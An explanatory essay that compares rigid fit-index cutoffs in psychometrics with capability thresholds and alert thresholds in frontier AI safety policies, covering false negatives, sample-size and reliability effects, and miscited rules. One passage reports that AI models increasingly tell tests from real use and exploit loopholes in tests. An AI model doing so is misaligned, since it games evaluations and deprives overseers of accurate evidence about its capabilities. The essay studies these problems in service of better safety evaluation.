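# What rigid cutoff rules in psychometrics teach about capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies

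## What a cutoff does in statistical testing and in AI safety policy

A cutoff is the value of a measured score at which a decision changes. Cutoffs are common in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measuring traits such as anxiety or mathematical skill. Psychologists use them to decide whether a questionnaire measures the traits its designers had in mind, whether its scores are consistent enough to use, and who passes an exam. Several of the best-known cutoffs came from narrow evidence, and researchers then applied them almost everywhere.

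Since 2023, AI companies have been publishing frontier safety policies, which are rules for finding and managing severe risks from their most capable AI models. These policies typically describe levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one of them. They are worth comparing with psychometric cutoffs because both turn an uncertain measurement into a yes or a no. The comparison is only an analogy, since a psychometric cutoff is a number applied to a formula's output, while the threshold in an AI policy is usually a sentence or two of English.

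### From a score to a decision

Suppose researchers accept any statistical model (a set of equations fitted to data) that scores .95 or more on some index of quality. They will keep a model that scores .951 and drop one that scores .949, although the evidence for the two is practically the same. They will also treat .951 and .999 alike. Using the cutoff discards information, but because the rule is set before the result is known, other people can check whether the researchers followed it. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends AI thresholds on much the same ground, arguing that without them, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

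Any such rule makes two kinds of error. In both fields a "positive" is an alarm, meaning a result that indicates a problem.

| | Statistical model of a questionnaire | Dangerous-capability test of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | The rule rejects a correct statistical model | The test flags an AI model that lacks the ability |
| False negative | The rule accepts a misspecified statistical model | The test clears an AI model that has the ability |

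Misspecification here means a difference between the structure a statistical model assumes and the structure that produced the data. In AI safety policy, a false positive causes expense and delay, and perhaps restrictions on harmless uses. A false negative can put a dangerous AI model on the market without the safeguards it needs.

Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other. On a hypothetical test, AI models without some ability score 40 on average and models with it score 60, with scores in each group normally distributed and a standard deviation of 10. An alarm set at 50 would have false positive and false negative rates of about 16% each. Lowering it to 45 would cut the false negative rate to about 7% but raise the false positive rate to about 31%. Reducing both requires a more precise test. If the standard deviation fell to 5, an alarm at 50 would have rates of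 about 2% each.

Psychometricians can estimate these rates because they can simulate data for which they know the right answer. Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner (2023) describe the procedure in *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis*. A researcher generates many data sets from a correct statistical model and many from one with a deliberate flaw, then looks for a cutoff that rejects no more than 5% of the first group and accepts no more than 5% of the second. Sometimes no such cutoff exists, especially when samples are small and the items measure poorly. AI evaluators have no comparable supply of AI models known to have or lack the ability to help build a weapon, so their error rates are mostly unknown.

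### How psychologists test a questionnaire

The Athlete Burnout Questionnaire has 15 items, which athletes answer on a scale from 1 ("Almost Never") to 5 ("Almost Always"). Five items concern exhaustion ("I feel overly tired from my sport participation"), five concern a reduced sense of accomplishment, and five concern devaluation, the feeling that the sport matters less than it did. The designers claim that the 15 answers reflect three separate traits. Nobody can observe the traits directly, so the claim has to be tested indirectly.

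Confirmatory factor analysis tests whether a stated number of unobserved traits can explain people's answers to a set of items. The researcher specifies in advance which items belong to which trait. Usually each item belongs to only one trait, and the statistical model fixes its links to the others at zero. Goretzko and colleagues found this assumption in 91.3% of the 1,011 statistical models they collected from the journal *Psychological Assessment*.

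Fifteen items yield 120 quantities for the statistical model to reproduce: 15 variances (how much the answers to each item vary) and 105 covariances (how much each pair of items varies together). The burnout model has 33 adjustable values for fitting them. Of these, 15 are loadings, which express how strongly each item depends on its trait, 15 are residual variances, which cover the variation the trait leaves unexplained, and 3 are correlations between the traits. The difference, 120 − 33 = 87, is the number of degrees of freedom (df), which is roughly the number of ways the data could fail to fit the statistical model.

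Software then chooses the 33 values that bring the implied variances and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones. The chi-square statistic (χ²) is the remaining gap multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of people. If the statistical model is exactly right, χ² averages about 87 and exceeds 110 only about 5% of the time. The chi-square test therefore rejects the statistical model when χ² exceeds 110.

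Suppose that 500 people fill in a questionnaire of this shape and χ² is 200. The test decisively rejects the statistical model, but the result depends heavily on sample size. If the true misfit is as large as this χ² suggests, a sample of 100 would give a χ² of about 109 on average, just short of rejection, and a sample of 2,000 would give about 540. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, considers the test reasonable for about 75 to 200 cases and notes that with 400 or more it is almost always significant. More fundamentally, the test evaluates the hypothesis that the statistical model is exactly true, and Goretzko and colleagues remark that this hardly ever holds for real data.

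Researchers usually get around this with fit indices, which are numbers that summarize how closely a statistical model reproduces the data. Three are widely used.

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) takes the amount by which χ² exceeds its expected value and spreads it over the degrees of freedom and the sample, N:

RMSEA = √( max(χ² − df, 0) / [df × (N − 1)] )

Zero is the best possible value. In the example the excess is 200 − 87 = 113, so the RMSEA is √(113 / (87 × 499)), or about .051.

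The comparative fit index (CFI) asks how much better the statistical model does than a baseline that assumes no relationships among the items at all. With χ²₀ and df₀ for the baseline:

CFI = 1 − max(χ² − df, 0) / max(χ²₀ − df₀, χ² − df, 0)

The best possible CFI is 1. The baseline for 15 items has 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 degrees of freedom, one for each covariance it sets to zero. If its χ² is 3,000, it exceeds its degrees of freedom by 2,895. The three-trait model's excess is 113, so the CFI is 1 − 113/2,895, or about .96, which means the model removes about 96% of the baseline's excess misfit.

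The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) works from the individual discrepancies and does not use χ². For each variance and covariance, take the observed value minus the implied value and divide by the standard deviations of the two items involved. Call the result d. With p items:

SRMR = √( Σd² / [p(p + 1)/2] )

SRMR is a kind of average, so it can hide a large local error. With 15 items, its divisor is 120. A statistical model that reproduced every variance exactly but missed every correlation by .05 would have an SRMR of about .047. A model that missed a single correlation by .30 and got everything else right would have an SRMR of only .027.

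*Calibrating fit-index cutoffs for sparse ordinal CFA* (Liu, Liu and Okech, 2026) gives the benchmarks that most researchers still apply: a CFI of about .95 or higher, an RMSEA of about .06 or lower and an SRMR of about .08 or lower. By these benchmarks, the example passes on CFI and RMSEA, although the chi-square test rejected it. According to Kenny, researchers compute a fit index mainly because chi-square is significant and they still want to call the fit good. For that reason, some methodologists would report chi-square alone. Kenny says most think fit indices are useful but warn against relying strictly on cutoffs.

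The same result can pass or fail depending on the cutoff chosen. In *Preliminary Psychometric Validation of the Teammate Burnout Questionnaire*, Appleby, Davis and colleagues (2022) gave the questionnaire to 290 team-sport athletes. Their statistical model had a χ² of 248.4 on 87 degrees of freedom, an RMSEA of .080 and a CFI of .899. It would fail the usual benchmarks on both RMSEA and CFI, but Appleby and colleagues used looser ones, around .08 for RMSEA and around .90 for CFI, and judged the fit acceptable. Both sets of cutoffs have published support, and the athletes' answers can't be used to determine which is right.

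### What a frontier safety policy contains

Most policies center on capability thresholds, each describing a level of AI ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common subjects are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

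Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first identifies the main foreseeable paths by which an AI model could lead to severe harm. It then defines the threshold, called a Critical Capability Level, as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks that may appear earlier.

Google then runs what it calls early warning evaluations, in which it tries to give the AI model suitable tools and computing power. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is generally called elicitation. Without it, a low score may reflect an inadequate test. The results are compared with an alert threshold, a test result set below the capability threshold that triggers closer assessment. Google's version may also draw on expert judgment. The gap between the two thresholds is a safety buffer,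 meant to keep a model from crossing the capability threshold unnoticed between rounds of tests. Using an alert threshold means accepting more false positives in order to have fewer false negatives.

When an AI model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and draws up a response plan. Most plans will include two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a stolen copy. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and monitoring how customers use it, limit what people can do with the released product. If the assessment finds that the model has not reached a threshold, Google deems the risk acceptable, because such a model should lack the capabilities that a severe scenario requires. If this finding is a false negative, Google will not carry out the rest of the procedure.

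The plan may also be to move the alert threshold, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the AI model is still far from the capability threshold. This is sensible if the alert was set too low. But a psychologist who replaces a cutoff of .95 with .90 after seeing a result of .899 is also moving a threshold, and an outsider can tell the two cases apart only by seeing the evidence behind the change.

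Policies differ in how much they require at each level. According to METR, OpenAI's policy has two tiers: an AI model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. Aviation regulators, for example, set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct link to what society cares about, but hard to apply to AI, which lacks the accident records and well-understood failure modes of aircraft. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are easier to measure but are, as the Forum's brief calls them, "an indirect proxy for risk".

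### How the policies arose and which laws require them

METR introduced the concept in 2023, and Anthropic published the first policy that September. OpenAI adopted its own framework the same year, and Google DeepMind (2024) followed on May 17, 2024. Four days later, as a summit opened in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai. Four more companies have joined since.

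*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a pledge reproduced in the document archive AGORA, calls for each company to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company may define them by capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether an AI model has breached them. Companies must also explain how they decided on their thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit not to develop or deploy the model at all.

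The Seoul pledge was voluntary, as were most such efforts in early 2026. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

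California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers of large frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

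The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code agree to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Both the Californian and European provisions on thresholds let companies decide where to set them but require companies to document their choices.

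### Harm, ability and score

Discussions of these policies often conflate three things that need separate arguments. The first is the harm feared, such as a mass-casualty attack with a biological weapon. The second is the ability that the policy describes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) refers to AI systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. The third is the test score used as evidence of that ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model released in 2025, Anthropic's evidence included trials measuring how much the model helped novices, as well as the model's accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

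The steps from score to ability and from ability to harm can each fail on their own. An AI model may answer the biology questions well but be of little help to a novice in a laboratory, which would make the score poor evidence of the ability. Or the model may have the ability, but harm may remain unlikely because the materials are hard to get or few people want to use them. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release. Concluding that a model is safe to release because it scored below the alert threshold therefore takes two further arguments, one linking the score to the ability and one linking the ability to the likely harm.

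Questionnaire research has the same layers. The harm might be a coach or clinician making poor decisions from burnout scores, the property of interest is whether the three-trait structure is right, and the score is the CFI. Kenny warns that a statistical model that fits well is not necessarily valid. Kenny's example is a model in which none of the estimated values differs significantly from zero, which can fit well while explaining nothing. False reassurance means treating a passing score as evidence of quality or safety when the test could not have shown the problem.

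The two fields are weak at different steps, however. Psychologists have an exact number, .95, but have trouble saying how much misspecification it represents, whereas AI companies describe the ability they worry about but often have no agreed number that would show an AI model has it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds for flexibility, while xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Criticism of rigid numbers therefore applies directly to some of these policies and hardly at all to others, at least until a company has to turn its description into a test.

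Once a company or researcher sets a cutoff, people have reasons to want the score on one side of it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In psychometrics, the simplest form of this is what Kenny calls cherry-picking, which means computing many fit indices and reporting the one that makes the desired point. AI companies have at least as much room to do the same, because they choose which tests to run and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that it has also become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, a problem with no equivalent in factor analysis.

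## The 1999 fit-index cutoffs: how they were derived and how they spread

The usual benchmarks for CFI, RMSEA and SRMR come from one simulation study. In the 1990s, many researchers accepted a statistical model if its CFI, or a similar index, was above .90. Hu and Bentler (1999), in *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis*, tested whether rules of thumb like this could separate correct models from incorrect ones. They were looking for objective benchmarks, as McNeish (2023) explains in lecture slides. They found the existing rule too lenient for all but one of the indexes they recommended.

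Hu and Bentler suggested stricter cutoffs with several warnings, but psychologists adopted the cutoffs and mostly ignored the warnings. Something similar could happen to the thresholds in AI safety policies if companies and regulators copy them from one another without the reasoning behind them.

### How the simulation worked

Hu and Bentler invented two populations, drew artificial samples from them, and fitted statistical models that they knew to be right or wrong.

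The first population, called the simple structure, had 15 items and three traits, with five items per trait, the same layout as the Athlete Burnout Questionnaire. Within each group of five, the loadings were .70, .70, .75, .80 and .80. The square of a loading is the share of an item's variance that the trait explains, so the traits explained between 49% and 64% of each item's variance. The correlations between the traits were .50, .40 and .30.

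The second population had a complex structure. It kept the same loadings and correlations, but three of the 15 items each had an additional loading of .70 on a second trait.

For each population, Hu and Bentler specified one correct statistical model and two with something missing:

| | Correct version | First misspecified version | Second misspecified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple structure | Three correlated traits, one trait per item | Omits the correlation of .50 | Omits the correlations of .50 and .40 |
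| Complex structure | The same, plus three extra loadings | Omits one extra loading | Omits two extra loadings |

*The Search for "Optimal" Cutoff Properties* (Sivo, Fan and colleagues, 2006), which repeated part of the study, sets out these structures in full. All four errors are omissions. Hu and Bentler left out the opposite error, a statistical model with unnecessary paths, because no fit index could detect it. The software can estimate the unnecessary values at close to zero, so in the population such a model fits as well as the correct one.

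The samples contained 150, 250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 simulated people, and the data followed seven different distributions. In one, the traits and the errors (the part of each answer that the traits don't explain) were both normally distributed. In three others, their kurtosis (how often extreme values occur) varied. For the last three, Hu and Bentler divided the traits and errors by a random quantity, which left them uncorrelated but no longer independent.

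They drew 200 samples for each combination of population, sample size and distribution. With two populations, six sample sizes and seven distributions, there were 84 combinations and 16,800 data sets. They fitted three statistical models to each data set, which gave 50,400 results, two thirds of them from misspecified models. The study therefore had thousands of results for each index, but all of them came from 15 items, three traits and practically one set of loadings.

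### The decision rule

Hu and Bentler then looked for a cutoff on each index that would reject at least 95% of the misspecified models and no more than 5% of the correct ones. When no cutoff did both, they accepted error rates of up to 10%.

McNeish illustrates the rule with a plot of RMSEA values, in which the correct statistical models form a hump near zero and the misspecified ones form a second hump to the right. The cutoff goes where about 95% of the second hump, but no more than about 5% of the first, lies above it. For one group of 200 samples, the rule would require rejecting at least 190 of the misspecified models and no more than 10 of the correct ones.

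This improved on earlier practice by replacing the personal experience of a few experts with a procedure that others could repeat, and by stating how often the cutoff should be wrong. But the 95% applies only to errors of the size that Hu and Bentler chose, a missing correlation of .50 or a missing loading of .70. If they had left out a loading of .20 instead, fewer of the misspecified models would have failed, and the same rule would have led to a different cutoff.

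Sivo and colleagues similarly argue that the 5% figure creates an illusion that 5% of correct statistical models are being rejected, when it is an artifact of the conditions in one simulation. A researcher who applies the cutoff to a questionnaire with 40 items and weaker loadings doesn't know the error rates.

The limits of 5% and 10% were also a choice. They are conventional in statistics, but a clinic using a questionnaire to make decisions about patients might accept many more false alarms to avoid a bad statistical model, and a researcher at an early stage might want the opposite. Hu and Bentler's cutoffs reflect one choice about this tradeoff, which someone who knows only that CFI should be .95 can't see.

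### Why the SRMR cutoff belongs with a second index

Fit indices differ in which kinds of error they detect well. Hu and Bentler (1998) found that SRMR was the most sensitive index when a statistical model left out correlations between traits, whereas CFI, RMSEA and several others were most sensitive to missing loadings. They therefore recommended pairing SRMR with an index from the second group.

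For example, one model in the simulations has the simple structure but omits the correlation of .50 between the first two traits. It therefore implies that the five items for the first trait are uncorrelated with the five items for the second. In the population, the 25 correlations between these items range from about .25 (.70 × .70 × .50) to .32 (.80 × .80 × .50). Errors of that size in 25 correlations give an SRMR of about .13, far above the cutoff of .08.

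CFI and RMSEA barely change. The strongest relationships among the 15 items are between items that share a trait, and the statistical model still reproduces those well. In a very large sample, its CFI would be about .97, because it fits much better than a baseline model with no relationships among the items, and its RMSEA would be about .05. Both values meet the usual benchmarks.

The pattern reverses with the complex structure, where RMSEA detects the error and SRMR misses it. Leaving out one item's extra loading mainly affects that item's correlations with the other 14, while SRMR averages over 120 quantities. Even if the model missed all 14 correlations by .20, its SRMR would be only √(14 × .04 / 120), or about .07, which is within the .08 cutoff. RMSEA is also roughly .07, but that exceeds its cutoff of .06.

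An SRMR cutoff of .08 therefore works only alongside a cutoff on another index, and a statistical model has to meet both. A researcher may overlook a loading of .70 by reporting only an SRMR of .07, or a correlation of .50 between two traits by reporting only CFI and RMSEA. The second mistake is easy to make because CFI and RMSEA look like separate evidence, although both are calculated from the same χ².

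Researchers often don't follow this advice. In *A literature review of model fit and model comparisons with confirmatory factor analysis*, Howard, Boudreaux and colleagues looked at more than 2,000 analyses in leading organizational science journals. They criticize three informal practices, including the use of inadvisable combinations of fit indices.

### What Hu and Bentler warned about

Hu and Bentler proposed a cutoff "close to" .95 and cautioned that it is difficult to name one cutoff for an index, because no value works equally well across sample sizes, estimation methods and distributions. They considered RMSEA less suitable for small samples, where it tends to reject too many correct statistical models.

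The replication by Sivo and colleagues gives an idea of how much sample size matters. They used the same six statistical models but let each one take a turn as the truth, which gave them 176,400 results. For each sample size, they then looked for the strictest cutoff that would not reject a single correct statistical model:

| People in the sample | Strictest CFI cutoff that rejects no correct model |
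|---|---|
| 150 | .95 |
| 250 | .97 |
| 500 | .98 |
| 1,000 or more | .99 |

For RMSEA, the corresponding value was about .06 with 150 people and about .02 with 2,500. The familiar benchmarks of .95 and .06 are thus about as strict as they can be for the smallest samples in the simulation, but lenient for larger ones. With 1,000 people, a CFI of .96 would be lower than that of any correct model in the replication, but a researcher following the benchmark would still accept the model.

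Some of the results were more favorable to Hu and Bentler. The shape of the distribution had almost no effect on the indices of correct statistical models, and which of the six models was the true one hardly affected most indices. However, Sivo and colleagues chose these six as a first step because they are closely related, and questioned how far the 1999 findings apply to other models. Marsh, Hau and Wen had already warned against overgeneralizing in the subtitle of *In search of golden rules* (2004), a critique of the whole approach.

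### How the numbers spread

Researchers cited the 1999 article 2,171 times in 2009 and 10,333 times in 2020. Part of the increase must be because more papers use confirmatory factor analysis, and a citation doesn't show that the researchers used the cutoffs as a strict rule, or used them at all. But few methodological articles in any field reach 10,000 citations in a year, and most people who cite this one are trying to say whether a questionnaire's statistical model fits, rather than studying fit indices.

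*Reporting Practices in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Jackson, Gillaspy and Purc-Stephenson, 2009) examined 194 studies, with 1,409 statistical models, published in American Psychological Association journals between 1998 and 2006. Nearly all the studies reported the chi-square test, but many left out more basic information, such as how the researchers had handled missing data or whether they had checked that the data were normally distributed.

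Jackson and colleagues also found that the reported values of some indices in the CFI family rose over the period, as one would expect if authors and reviewers were moving from .90 to .95. Researchers may have built better questionnaires, revised their statistical models until the values were high enough, or failed to publish results that fell short. Jackson and colleagues looked for cherry-picking of indices and found no statistically significant evidence of it. This suggests that cherry-picking was not widespread in the period they studied, although a review of published papers cannot detect statistical models that nobody submitted.

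By the second review, the choice of indices had become almost uniform. Goretzko and colleagues collected 1,011 statistical models from articles published between 2015 and 2020. The articles reported a CFI for 998 of these models and an RMSEA for 975. Goretzko and colleagues note that researchers often apply simple cutoffs outside the very narrow simulation conditions they came from, and they give the 1999 study as their example.

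An editorial titled *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* describes the habit that resulted. In its example, a researcher runs a confirmatory factor analysis on a new questionnaire, gets an RMSEA of .02, a CFI of .98 and an SRMR of .03, and concludes that the data support the intended structure, "probably just as 99% of other researchers working in assessment would." The 99% is a guess, but the editorial appeared in a specialist journal whose readers were in a position to dispute it. The editorial's answer to whether the conclusion is right is "Maybe – maybe not!", because many influences on a fit index have nothing to do with how wrong the statistical model is.

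### How sources got credit for rules they never stated

Researchers kept using the older cutoff of .90, as Appleby and colleagues did in 2022 for the Teammate Burnout Questionnaire. Unlike the .95 cutoff, it was never established by a study.

In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) traced the .90 rule to the 1980 article by Bentler and Douglas Bonett that researchers usually cite for it. The article has very little about .90. Bentler and Bonett wrote that it would take experience to learn which values of the normed fit index and the Tucker-Lewis index were meaningful, and that in their own experience statistical models with values below .9 "can usually be improved substantially."

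Bentler and Bonett's observation that a statistical model scoring below .90 can usually be improved doesn't imply that one scoring above .90 is good, but the popular version of the rule makes that inference. Researchers also extended the rule to other indices. Several articles cite Bentler and Bonett's 1980 article for the claim that a CFI above .90 shows good fit, although Bentler did not introduce the CFI until 1990.

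Lance and colleagues measured how common this was. They searched 11 major journals in organizational research and related fields from 2000 to 2004 and found 72 citations of the 1980 article. Of these, 40 concerned other matters, such as the chi-square test. The remaining 32 involved the cutoff of .90:

| Use of the 1980 article | Number of articles |
|---|---|
| Credited it with the rule that an index above .90 shows good fit | 22 |
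| Used .90 without explicitly crediting the article | 8 |
| Reported accurately what it contains | 2 |

More than two thirds of the citations that concerned the cutoff were wrong about the source. The sample is small and comes from one area of research, and Lance and colleagues stress that they also found many accurate citations. They take no position on whether .90 is a good cutoff, and a rule can be sensible even if the citation behind it is wrong. But in most of these cases, the cited source provided no evidence for the rule.

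The distortion began early and happened in small steps. In 1988, one group of methodologists correctly reported the 1980 article's point that values below .9 usually leave room for improvement. In the same year, another article cited Bentler and Bonett for the view that researchers generally consider values above .90 to indicate a good fit. In 1992 Bentler, looking back at the 1980 article, wrote that excellent statistical models have a normed fit index "above .90 or so." Researchers could then have cited that statement for the popular version, which the 1980 article did not support.

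Lance and colleagues found the same pattern with a cutoff for reliability, the share of variation in a score that reflects the trait and not random error. Researchers commonly cite a 1978 textbook by Jum Nunnally for the rule that a reliability of .70 is acceptable. Of 90 citations of the book in the same journals, 40 concerned this rule. Nunnally matched the cutoff to what was at stake, but most later citations that gave a cutoff included only the lowest number. Nunnally considered .70 enough for the early stages of research, when one wants to save time and energy, and .80 adequate for basic research. Where important decisions about a person depend on the exact score, the minimum was .90 and the desirable standard was .95.

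A third case involves an index of how closely a group's members agree, which researchers use to decide whether they may average the members' answers. Twelve articles credited its cutoff of .70 to a 1984 paper by James, Demaree and Wolf, which does not mention it. Lance and colleagues could find only two original sources, a 1987 telephone call that a later author cited as a personal communication and a 1988 book chapter that, as far as they could tell, no one had ever cited.

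Lance and colleagues attribute this to ordinary citation habits. Researchers who need support for a cutoff often cite a recent article that used it, without going back to the original source. Others copy the original reference from that article without reading it. Lance and colleagues paraphrase the attitude as "they got away with it, why can't we?" The number is easy to copy correctly at each step, but the conditions attached to it take a paragraph to explain, so they are dropped first.

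Unlike the cutoffs in these cases, Hu and Bentler's have a real source, which contains something close to the numbers people attribute to it. Researchers tend to leave out the pairing with SRMR, the words "close to" and the dependence on sample size.

### Why a fixed number was useful

It would be too easy to put the success of these cutoffs down to laziness. They solved several problems that researchers had.

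One reason the cutoffs spread was that the chi-square test is of little use in large samples, which are common. More than half of the statistical models in Goretzko and colleagues' collection came from samples of over 400 people, and about a quarter from more than 1,000. Without another standard, researchers with the most data would have had to report that nearly all their models failed.

Fit indices offered another standard, but their values mean little on their own. Doctors can interpret a temperature of 39°C because they have seen many patients with and without a fever, but nobody had comparable experience with a CFI of .93. Sivo and colleagues point out that the indices also have different scales and respond to different features of a statistical model, so experience with one doesn't transfer to the next. They quote the view that judging fit can never be reduced entirely to numbers, but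 add that researchers still need clear guidance. Goretzko and colleagues write of a "desire for categorical decisions," such as calling the fit good or bad.

Researchers already had too many rules to choose from. Besides the .90 rule, methodologists in the 1980s and early 1990s had proposed a χ² of no more than two to five times the degrees of freedom, a "critical N" of 200, and an RMSEA of about .08 or less. Most of these rules reflected their inventors' judgment. The 1999 article covered many indices at once and supported its suggestions with thousands of simulated samples. Even Marsh, Hau and Wen, who disagreed with its reasoning, called its approach more rigorous than the earlier rules of thumb.

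A shared cutoff also saved reviewers and journal editors work. A reviewer can compare a CFI with .95 in seconds, without having the data or knowing much about burnout or anxiety. Judging whether a particular statistical model's misfit matters would take hours, and two reviewers might reach different conclusions. Authors benefit too, because they know the standard before they collect data and can point to it if a reviewer demands something stricter. A regulator reading an AI company's safety report also has little time and no access to the underlying data, and so has the same reasons to want a number.

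Once many people follow a rule, it becomes risky for one person to abandon it. An author with a CFI of .96 can justify the model's fit with one sentence and a citation, while an author who argues that .93 is acceptable for a particular questionnaire has to write an extra page and hope that the reviewers agree, even if the model with the lower CFI is the better one.

Software can make a habit even harder to break. Researchers use the fourth rule that Lance and colleagues traced to decide how many traits a set of items reflects. They keep every factor whose eigenvalue (a measure of how much variation it accounts for) is greater than 1. Simulations from the 1980s onward showed that this usually keeps too many factors. The makers of major statistics packages made the rule the default, and it was still the default in 2006. Of 22 articles citing the rule's source that Lance and colleagues could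 read in full, 19 cited it to support using the rule and only three mentioned the rule's shortcomings. More accurate methods existed, but researchers had to know about them and take extra steps to use them.

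## Why one fit-index cutoff does not suit every statistical model

The value of a fit index depends on how wrong the statistical model is, but also on how well the items measure their traits, how many items there are, how many people answer them and how the software treats the answers. A single cutoff therefore does not suit every questionnaire. Methodologists call these other influences nuisance parameters. *Why Psychological Assessment Needs to Start Worrying About Model Fit* cites work by Saris, Satorra and van der Veld in which suitable cutoffs "vary dramatically" with them. Similarly, an alert score that one AI company set for its own test may not suit a different test at another company.

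### The reliability paradox

Suppose two traits correlate at .50, each has five equally good items, and a statistical model wrongly fixes the correlation at zero. Random error in the answers weakens the visible relationship between the two sets of items. If the total score for each trait has a reliability of ρ, the two totals correlate at only .50 × ρ. Ten items yield 55 variances and covariances, and the statistical model has 20 adjustable values, which leaves 35 degrees of freedom. Without sampling error, the misfit F and the RMSEA are then:

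F = −ln(1 − (.50 × ρ)²)

RMSEA = √(F / 35)

The statistical model makes the same mistake in every row of this table, and only the quality of the items changes:

| Reliability of each total | Loading of each item | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .42 | .36 | .036 | .04 | .85 |
| .57 | .46 | .049 | .07 | .89 |
| .87 | .76 | .077 | .19 | .95 |
| .94 | .87 | .084 | .26 | .97 |

The items in the 1999 simulation had a reliability of about .87. At that level, RMSEA and SRMR both exceed their usual limits of .06 and .08, so a researcher would notice the missing correlation. At a reliability of .57, both indices are within their limits. Hancock and Mueller (2011) called this the reliability paradox, because the statistical model seems to fit better when the items measure the traits less well.

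According to *An overview of structural equation modeling*, Fornell and Larcker pointed out that almost any statistical model, correct or not, will fit adequately if the items correlate weakly enough. In simulations by Heene and colleagues (2011), chi-square, RMSEA and SRMR all fell when the traits explained less of each item's variance, even though the statistical models were still misspecified. *A Simulation Study on the Interaction Effects of Underfactoring and Nuisance Parameters* (2025) found the same pattern for statistical models with too few traits. Lower loadings made the missing trait harder to detect with RMSEA and SRMR, and the 1999 cutoffs often led to false negatives.

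CFI shows the opposite pattern in the table because it compares the model with a baseline that assumes no relationships among the items. When the items barely correlate, that baseline is not far wrong, so a missing correlation makes up a larger share of the total misfit. The usual benchmarks therefore contradict one another. At a reliability of .57, the model with the error passes on RMSEA and SRMR but fails on CFI, while at .94 it fails on the first two and passes on CFI. At .57, a researcher who follows the advice to pair SRMR with a second index would catch the error with CFI but miss it with RMSEA.

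Poor items can also cause a CFI cutoff to reject correct statistical models. When the statistical model has little to explain, chance differences between samples have a large effect on CFI. In samples of 200 people, with 15 items and loadings of .40, about one correct statistical model in 20 would have a CFI below roughly .85. *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices* reports simulated settings in which a CFI cutoff of .813 rejects 5% of correct statistical models. A cutoff of .95 would reject far more than 5% in those settings.

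The paradox gives a team that wants a low RMSEA no incentive to write better items. McNeish and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the loadings alongside the fit indices, and *Psychometric Properties of the Italian Version of the Young Schema Questionnaire L-3* repeats this advice. A reader who sees an RMSEA of .04 and loadings of .35 can then tell that the low RMSEA may not mean much.

### The 1999 simulation with better and worse items

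McNeish and Melissa Wolf repeated the 1999 design with items of different quality. They kept the misspecification the same and looked for the RMSEA value that would detect it in samples of at least 1,000 people:

| Factor reliability | RMSEA cutoff that detects the error |
|---|---|
| .42 | None |
| .57 | .018 |
| .94 | .089 |

The cutoff is about five times as high in the last row as in the middle one. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 responses to a questionnaire with a factor reliability of .57 and gets an RMSEA of .035. That is nearly twice the value that indicates the error, but it is below .06, so the statistical model gets a false pass under the .06 rule.

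A second researcher has a much better questionnaire, with a factor reliability of .94, and gets an RMSEA of .075. The misfit is smaller than the error in the simulation would produce, but the .06 rule rejects this statistical model after accepting the first researcher's worse one. This is a false rejection only by the standard of the 1999 study, which was designed to catch errors of a certain size. The second researcher's model does have some flaw, because an exactly correct model would have an RMSEA close to zero in a sample this large.

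In the first row, no cutoff works. Even when a statistical model with 87 degrees of freedom is correct, chance alone gives it an RMSEA above .016 in about 5% of samples of 1,000. The cutoff of .018 is barely above that level. With even worse items, the misspecified statistical models fall into the same range as the correct ones, so no RMSEA value can separate them.

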